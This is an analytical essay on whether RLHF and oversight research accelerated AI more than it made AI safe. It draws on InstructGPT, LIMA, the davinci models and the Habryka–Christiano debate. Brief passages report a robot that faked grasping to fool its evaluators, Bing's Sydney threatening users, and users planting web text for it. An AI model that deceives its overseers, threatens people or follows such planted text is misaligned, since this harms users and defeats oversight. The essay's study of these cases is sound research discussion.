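# Did research on human feedback and AI oversight speed up AI more than it made AI safe?

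## Feedback training and the charge against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of the method in 2017, partly out of concern that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from people's. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT. By 2023 RLHF had become the main way of preparing large language models for release (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

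Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment, roughly the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and an engineering tool for deployed products. Surveys of the safety field, such as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), count it as safety research. But some critics who worry about AI risk argue that RLHF and later research on supervising AI systems mostly made models useful and profitable. They say this brought dangerous systems closer while adding little safety.

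### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot starts as a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the network can continue almost any text, but continuing a text is a different task from answering a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer requests. One sample request in the paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A pretrained model might well continue with four more requests of the same kind, because web pages contain lists like that.

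Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes a model's behaviour. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage. A model trained this way will at least try to give five ideas about the career. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as inventing a fact, from a trivial one, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also teaches the model to copy the weak demonstrations along with the good ones.

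The next step is to collect comparisons. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the career request twice. Answer A gives five concrete steps, such as asking for a different project or finding a mentor. Answer B gives three, then digresses into a paragraph about the importance of passion. A labeller reads both and picks A, and doesn't have to supply anything else. Choosing is usually less work than writing, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people compare more consistently than they score. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contain a fair amount of noise and honest disagreement.

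The comparisons train a reward model. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, a score for the whole answer. For pairs of answers, training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. $D$ is the set of human comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applied to the preferred answer's score minus the other's, it gives the predicted probability that a person would choose $y_w$. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and Christiano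 and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

For example, early in training the reward model might score A at 0.2 and B at 1.2. The gap is −1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 27%, and the loss on this pair is 1.31. Training changes $\theta$ to raise A's score relative to B's. If the two scores swap, the predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that their labellers' own demonstrations average zero.

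The reward model can now score answers that no person has read, and this makes the last stage affordable. The language model writes fresh answers to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that PPO maximises, on average over prompts and the model's own answers, is the score minus a penalty:

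$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average logarithm of the ratio, taken over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

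If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the model 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to write answer A, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, and A's total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Answer B has become half as likely, which gives it a small bonus and a total of about 0.27. The reward model might also mistakenly give 2.0 to a string of empty flattery that the frozen copy would almost never write. If training has made that string three million times as likely, the penalty is about 1.5 and the total only about 0.5. PPO therefore favours A despite the faulty score.

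Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the text the reward model trained on, where the scores can be trusted. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues rewarded a model for continuing stories in a positive tone. They warned that without the penalty the continuations would become incoherent.

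Developers can repeat the cycle with comparisons of the improved model's outputs. OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small changes to the data. Trainers wrote both sides of practice conversations, then ranked alternative replies. Later variants replace the labeller with a model (AI feedback) or score each step of a solution separately (process reward models).

### Why safety researchers wanted it

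Many goals are hard to write down even though people can easily recognise when they have been met. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designer would have to express success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies it without doing what the designer wanted. In the best-known demonstration of feedback training, a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, reports that staff also spent two hours writing a backflip formula by hand and got a clumsier flip. It presents removing hand-written goals as a step towards safe AI.

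It also reports that a robot meant to grasp an object learned instead to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the human evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth. The general problem remained, because training on human judgements can be no more reliable than the judgements themselves.

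Research on that difficulty is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it for the problem of training AI systems well with only a limited amount of human supervision. RLHF addressed this directly, since Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, instead defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Its example is whether people with no medical training, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model may have been trained on more medical writing than any doctor has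 read, along with a great deal of nonsense, and the supervisors cannot easily tell the two apart.

RLHF was meant as the first step towards solving this harder problem. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. When a task is too hard for people to evaluate, they propose training assistants by the same method to help. These assisted judgements then train a more capable system, and the process repeats. Bowman and colleagues also expected oversight techniques to build on RLHF. This line of work has stayed somewhat apart from mainstream AI research. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes it as popular among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and little pursued elsewhere. *Comprehension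 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

Feedback training went from simulated robots to ChatGPT in a little over five years. Researchers had long trained simple agents on human ratings, and the Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, but in June 2017 Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. In November 2018 Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set it out as a research programme for alignment. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in September 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They could change the model's style with 5,000 comparisons, but when they trained it to summarise with 60,000, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source.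 A year later Stiennon and colleagues produced much better summaries, and a model trained on feedback beat one ten times its size that had only imitated human examples. In December 2021 *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant as a test bed. OpenAI described InstructGPT, whose answers its labellers strongly preferred to GPT-3's, in March 2022. Anthropic followed in April with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

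### Alignment tax and capabilities externality

An alignment tax is the performance developers give up, or the extra cost they bear, to make a model behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense inference and translation after RLHF. They recovered most of the loss by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well. The tax can also be negative. Bai and colleagues found severe taxes in small models, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on standard language tests after RLHF.

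Safety researchers had hoped for a low alignment tax. Leike and colleagues made it a design requirement that aligned training carry no penalty in cost or performance, because a penalty would give developers a reason to build unaligned systems. By that reasoning, a negative tax, where the training improves performance, is better still. But critics object to safety research producing such performance gains.

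Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for an unplanned rise in a model's general capabilities (its accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on ordinary tasks) that results from work to improve its safety. They cite RLHF as a likely source because "users prefer smarter models", so training on users' preferences can amount to training for intelligence. They consider the net effect of greater capabilities on safety unclear, since a more capable model may avoid some mistakes and do more damage with others. They therefore ask safety researchers to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway. The overlap between safety and capabilities research was visible from the start in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recommended research on agents that see their reward only part of the time, noting that this would probably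 help reinforcement learning whatever its relevance to safety.

In arguments about RLHF, people use the term more broadly than this definition and tend to conflate three effects. Two of these are a more capable model, which can do things that no prompt could have made it do before, and a more usable model, which does on a plain request what previously took a skilled user and a carefully built prompt. Bowman and colleagues separate the two by counting a model as already capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as adding a few worked examples to the prompt, makes it perform well. After RLHF, the larger models of Bai and colleagues did better on questions posed without examples and about the same when the prompt included some, which looks more like a gain in usability than a new ability.

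The remaining effect happens outside the model, so benchmark scores don't measure it. A popular product can draw money, researchers and competitors into the field, and these can speed up the next generation of models even if the product has no new abilities.

### The charge

As an argument, the charge against feedback training has four premises:

1. Feedback training made language models much more useful.
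2. That usefulness sped up the development of dangerous AI.
3. Without the work of safety researchers, this would not have happened as soon.
4. The safety gained was small by comparison.

If all four hold, the research sped up AI more than it made AI safe. Critics make a similar case against later work on step-level rewards, critique models and AI feedback.

The premise about usefulness needs a baseline. Nearly any post-training looks like a large gain over a raw pretrained model, so a charge against RLHF in particular has to rest on a comparison with what supervised fine-tuning and good prompting could have done. Making existing abilities easier to use would be enough to satisfy the premise, since customers do not care whether an ability is new or was previously hard to reach.

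The critics make the further claim that feedback training sped up dangerous development. The chatbots of 2022 were not the systems that worried them most, so their argument is that the chatbots led to investment, competition, and the earlier arrival of larger models.

If other developers would have found the same method a year later, safety researchers are responsible for at most about a year of acceleration. Their credit for whatever safety the method provides is limited in the same way, because those developers would have provided it a year later too.

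Weighing safety against speed is harder because they have no common unit. Critics have to estimate how much risk each month of speedup adds, which depends on what people would have done with the extra month. Defenders have to estimate how much credit RLHF deserves as the first step toward future oversight methods, which depends on whether those methods end up working.

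## How much of ChatGPT's usefulness came from human feedback

At least five things changed between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a stronger pretrained model, tuned it on example answers, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also built the product around conversation and let anyone use it for free. How much ChatGPT's usefulness counts against RLHF depends on how much of the improvement the other four changes would have produced without it.

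In early 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Habryka thought it was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought that imitating good example dialogues worked nearly as well, and that a ChatGPT trained only that way would have had a very similar effect. Christiano was judging his own work, and Habryka had already been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models.

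### InstructGPT

OpenAI ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues built all their InstructGPT models from GPT-3 and compared them with GPT-3, so neither a stronger base model nor a chat window can explain the differences.

The judges were the same 40 or so contractors who supplied the training data. OpenAI found them through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and OpenAI mostly chose people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. To check that the models had not just learned this group's preferences, OpenAI also hired labellers who had taken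 no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge, but it followed instructions more often. In an example the researchers picked to illustrate the difference, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, while the largest InstructGPT model wrote a story.

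Comparing models of the same size separates the effects of the training steps. Each row below shows how often labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to another model that started from the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Rival | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a plain prompt | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labellers' answers | 73% |
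| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0 | 79% |

The supervised model in the third row is the right baseline for assessing the charge against RLHF, because it had the same pretraining and had learned from the labellers' demonstrations. Labellers still preferred the RLHF model's answer nearly three times in four, which is hard to reconcile with the view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

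Ouyang and colleagues rank the supervised model above GPT-3 with a good prompt, although InstructGPT beat both by about the same margin. That similarity alone would suggest that supervised tuning added nothing beyond good prompting, but the margins of error, two to four percentage points, leave room for a difference. The search for a good prompt was also modest. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for candidates, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest.

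The 73% figure probably overstates RLHF's advantage somewhat. The RLHF model was trained on all the rankings as well as the supervised model's demonstrations, so it used much more human labour. Nobody trained a supervised model on demonstrations that cost as much as the rankings did. RLHF also optimises for labellers' preferences, so judging it by those preferences favours it. Some more concrete measures did improve. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%, though that comparison covers supervised tuning and RLHF together.

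FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rephrased as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and the results were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So part of InstructGPT's advantage came from training on real customers' requests. That part is separate from the training methods, supervised learning and RLHF, and competitors without customers could not easily copy it.

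The tuning took little computation compared with pretraining. OpenAI spent 3,640 petaflop/s-days on pretraining GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second. Training the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training the largest RLHF model took 60. Together they used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, though this leaves out experimental runs and the labellers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that tuning made models more helpful to their customers than a hundredfold increase in size did. They presented this as good news for alignment, because developers will use a technique that needs so little computation. The result is also among the best evidence for the critics' premise that the tuning made language models more useful.

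### Exam scores and open-ended questions

Scores on tests of ability changed much less than people's preference for the model's answers. InstructGPT's training mixed pretraining text into the RLHF stage to limit the alignment tax, the loss of ability that RLHF can cause. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference, but still did worse on two tests of reading comprehension and on translation. Strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its pre-RLHF version, worked less well than mixing in pretraining text.

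Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their small models' scores but raised their larger models' scores on every language test in the comparison except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. RLHF also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had first tuned on code, presumably because they followed instructions better. The researchers warn that anyone who had studied only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much RLHF harms a model's abilities. Their result doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised tuning, though, because they skipped the demonstration stage and compared the tuned models with raw ones.

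OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a cleaner test of ability. On a set of multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, with gains on some exams and losses on others. The prompts contained sample questions with worked explanations, which showed the pretrained model what kind of answer to give. Questions that call for a written answer are a less fair comparison, because OpenAI posed them as simple requests, adding one sample essay where the exam required a formal essay. A model that has learned to follow instructions probably has an advantage on these questions, regardless of what it knows.

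*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) asks open-ended questions about literature and language, and human graders score the answers. The pretrained versions of DeepSeek V3 and Ministral 3 14B earned 2.7% and 2.5% of the available marks, far below their post-trained versions. The pretrained versions responded to every question but rarely gave the analysis it called for. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of post-training, because the prompts and length limits also differed between versions. It also reflects all of post-training rather than preference training alone.

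The two results are compatible because a pretrained model can have an ability that shows up with a good exam prompt but not with a plain question. Members of the public type plain questions, so the second test is closer to their daily use.

### A thousand good examples

If post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, it might need very little data and no reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this at Meta in *LIMA* by fine-tuning LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They wrote 200 of the pairs themselves and took most of the rest from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a forum for short fiction. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of commercial models on 300 new prompts.

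In 65% of cases, the workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the one from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also beat Alpaca 65B, which the researchers had made by tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 lower-quality examples. In experiments on a smaller model, using more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

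Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca supports it well, because both started from the same LLaMA model. The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence about RLHF, because that model had different pretraining and the result counts ties in LIMA's favour. GPT-4 and Claude, whose developers had used human or AI feedback, still beat LIMA more often than they lost to it.

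LIMA's data also reflected human preferences. The researchers included top-voted answers from Stack Exchange, and the votes are a kind of comparison by thousands of readers. LIMA shows that a developer who can pick out a thousand very good answers gets a usable assistant without a reward model. The model was less good at declining harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

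### The two davinci models

Two OpenAI models from 2022 seem to offer a natural experiment on the effect of RLHF. OpenAI was already selling developers access to text-davinci-002 when it released text-davinci-003 on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT. It had trained the older model to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the newer one with a reward model and PPO, as in the InstructGPT paper.

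Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002. Scale supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had a commercial interest in the answer, but its results were mixed. One test was labeling 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt contained four examples, the older model scored 91.6% and the newer one 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model was more than 30% ahead and about as accurate as the older model had been with them. The newer model's poems rhymed, which the older model's mostly did not. It was also wordier, averaging 42 words when Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for the older model.

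As in the exam results, there seems to be little or no gain when the prompt explains the task and a large gain when it doesn't. Christiano, who had seen other head-to-head comparisons, called the effect real but modest.

A flaw in the experiment could hide much of RLHF's effect. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the highly rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 came from "a mix of previously trained models". He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some of them were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate RLHF models, and the comparison understates what RLHF contributed. The comparison could also overstate RLHF's contribution. OpenAI noted that models with the same training method might have different training data, so some of text-davinci-003's improvement may come from better data.

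Describing text-davinci-002 as "without RLHF" can mislead, because the model was trained to imitate outputs that labellers had rated. It depended on human feedback but didn't use reinforcement learning. Critics of feedback research as a whole can therefore count the model as a product of that research, but if they object only to RLHF, they have to count it as the alternative that OpenAI was already selling.

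The instruction-following models that developers paid for through most of 2022 had not gone through the PPO stage, but few outsiders knew this at the time. OpenAI announced its InstructGPT models in January 2022 and did not explain until October that the versions on sale used a different method from the one in the paper. In the meantime, many researchers assumed text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model and blamed RLHF for its quirks, such as its tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly. A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving people. Others in that discussion replied that the documentation was easy to misread but contained no explicit lie.

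### The chat window

ChatGPT's builders did not describe it as a technical leap. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance" (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*). John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who also worked on it, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024) that the company already had instruction-following models before ChatGPT. Those models were meant to spare people the careful prompting that pretrained models required.

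OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT within days of each other. Both belonged to its GPT-3.5 family and had been trained with RLHF. Developers could use text-davinci-003 through a paid programming interface, while anyone could use ChatGPT on a free web page, and only ChatGPT became a sensation. RLHF and a stronger base model were clearly not enough to produce that response without the chat format and free access.

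Christiano put most weight on these two changes. He added that the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, so the first one that was easy to try was bound to cause a shock. He expected people to realize what models could do soon anyway, at the latest with GPT-4.

A free chat window alone would not have been enough either, because a pretrained GPT-3 would have answered many questions with more questions. Training for conversation was part of the change, and it could be done largely with examples. Zhou and colleagues added 30 hand-written conversations to LIMA's training set and found that its multi-turn dialogue improved dramatically. The base model also mattered. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

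Each of these changes depended on the others, so dividing the credit into percentages would mean little. Most people would have found the chat window useless without the tuning, and the tuned model would have stayed with developers if there had been no chat window. It makes more sense to compare RLHF with its nearest substitute, a ChatGPT tuned only on good dialogues. OpenAI never released such a model, though Microsoft may have done so by accident.

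### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and in long conversations it insulted and threatened users. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum post that collected examples, called them worse than anything its author had seen people trick ChatGPT into doing. The author was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed and worried that such behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models.

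The writer Gwern Branwen proposed another explanation in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and that live search results in its prompt made it even less predictable. The programmer Simon Willison repeated this in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, calling it speculation that matched his own suspicions. He also quoted Branwen's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF because OpenAI would not share its costly user feedback data.

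Habryka thought Sydney provided the test case that the argument had lacked. According to Branwen, Microsoft had spent a few months using the next best method after RLHF, and Habryka called the resulting product economically unviable. If so, a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and that supervised fine-tuning on good data could do much better. Sydney repeated itself a lot, he said, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

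Both men relied on an outsider's inference about how Microsoft had trained the model. Branwen later edited his comment to say that his guess had been confirmed and that Sydney was a GPT-4 without RLHF. This strengthens the first step of Habryka's argument, though it is still an outsider's report, not an account from Microsoft or OpenAI. It does not answer Christiano's objection. Sydney differed from ChatGPT in its base model, its tuning data, the time Microsoft spent on it and its access to the web, and any of these could have contributed to its behavior. Some users planted text on web pages for Sydney to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not face at the time.

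The episode does show that the average quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to whether a company can release the model. Suppose one model gives a disgraceful answer once in 1,000 conversations and another once in 100,000. In a test with 300 prompts like LIMA's, both would probably produce none. In a service with a million conversations a day, the first would produce 1,000 such answers daily and the second 10. If Branwen is right, GPT-4 is an example, since RLHF barely changed its exam scores but Sydney and the finished GPT-4 were very different products.

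One participant in the dispute guessed that supervised tuning and RLHF differ modestly in the quality of their good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. A plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers but seldom corrects the bad ones it would give. In RLHF, the model generates its own answers during training, and the reward model can give bad ones low scores. Habryka also thought that writing demonstrations to steer a model away from every controversial statement would take far more work than penalising such statements as they came up.

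RLHF prevents only what its labellers penalise. During training, OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the model generally followed harmful instructions. When told to be offensive, it was more offensive than GPT-3. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for the harmlessness comparisons they had crowd workers try to provoke harmful replies. Their models trained on helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke than those trained on both. For a company worried about embarrassment, the comparisons that penalise bad behaviour matter at least as much as the reinforcement learning.

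The critics are right that RLHF made models more useful, but it added less than they sometimes suggest. Supervised tuning alone had already given developers a useful product in 2022. RLHF then improved models noticeably, mostly in how well they handled plain requests. It may also have made OpenAI willing to release a chatbot to the whole public, which would have mattered more for the race that followed. The only evidence for this is one badly trained chatbot and a plausible mechanism. To settle it, someone would have to train the same base model with and without RLHF, on the same labelling budget, and expose both versions to hostile users. No one has published that experiment.

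### What preference training adds now

These comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have changed their methods since. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the standard method was at first InstructGPT's sequence of supervised tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes used supervised tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while closed recipes used many rounds of RLHF. In 2025, reinforcement learning for reasoning became central. By 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

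DPO trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO also takes less compute than PPO because it generates no new answers during training. But this means the model is not scored on the answers it currently tends to write, and that scoring might be the feature of PPO that matters most for preventing bad answers.

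Researchers still struggle to isolate what preference training contributes. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. Even with such copies, comparing a model before and after a stage can be misleading, because each stage builds on the earlier ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training the same models in five ways, all beginning with supervised tuning. One stops there, one adds DPO, one adds a form of reinforcement learning, and two add both in opposite orders. No one outside OpenAI could run a similar experiment on the davinci models.

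*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a review of these methods, gives an account that fits the older evidence. Supervised tuning makes a range of useful behaviours available, and preference training then changes which of them the model tends to produce, including in style, safety and output quality. According to the review, preference training is still useful because supervised tuning only partly settles which behaviours the model tends to produce, but preference training works mostly with abilities the model already has.

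The idea that post-training is superficial has held up less well for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the work that followed LIMA and accepts that much of the difference between pretrained models and chatbots lies in a small set of stylistic words, which small prompts or careful data selection can change. Its own experiments suggest that the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, go deeper than style. Those abilities come mainly from kinds of training other than preference comparisons.

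*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) used copies of models saved after each stage of training, which most researchers lack. It tested how two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, infer rules from examples in a prompt and when they defer instead of deciding. In the versions built to follow instructions, preference tuning made the models more likely to defer and worse at inferring a cut-off point from the examples. In the version of OLMo 3 built for reasoning, accuracy fell with supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning changed nothing. The test is narrow, but it shows that the same training stage can matter in one recipe and have no effect in another. Developers often build the supervised data for reasoning models from the outputs of older models, which may already have been through preference training. The effects of that earlier training would then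 appear to come from supervised tuning, as may have happened with text-davinci-002.

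## Did a more useful product speed up AI development?

ChatGPT could have brought dangerous AI closer only if people used it in large numbers, their use attracted money and competitors that would otherwise have come later, and the money made more powerful models arrive sooner. The evidence is good for the first of these steps and weaker for each later one.

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. About 13 million people a day visited the site in January, more than twice as many as in December.

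The best evidence that this attracted money is the timing of decisions at rival companies. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, GPT-3 led researchers at Google and Meta to ask for the resources to train very large language models in 2020, but their executives were not interested. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, proposed pooling its computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT prompted a "code red". Google then merged its two AI laboratories, Meta put its full resources into catching up, and Chinese investors began funding huge models now that they could see a way to earn the money back. This suggests that ChatGPT's popularity persuaded executives to invest when GPT-3's technical progress had not. It is less clear how much difference ChatGPT made, because they might have reacted in the same way to GPT-4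 a few months later.

Habryka worried about the new competitors as well as the money. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the labs then in the lead, and he expected AI to be harder to regulate once both had committed to it. Another participant in the discussion replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and that startling products might make the public more willing to support regulation.

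Nobody has measured how extra investment affects when powerful AI arrives. The most explicit estimates come from the 2023 exchange between Habryka and Christiano.

### Weeks or months

Habryka initially guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought this was unreasonable. He argued that investment also depended on GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, OpenAI's existence and much else, and that crediting each cause with so large an effect would explain many times the actual variation in investment. He later withdrew part of this objection because the total variation depends on the sum of the independent causes' variances, not the sum of their effects. If total investment could easily have been $100 billion higher or lower, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

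Much of the remaining disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka meant all investment in AI in 2023, which he estimated at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised the definition was so broad, and said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to that total. Another participant thought the total was inflated, because a company that invested $50 billion in a year, spending two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, would need about 55,000 people, a large part of its staff. If the total were smaller, $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

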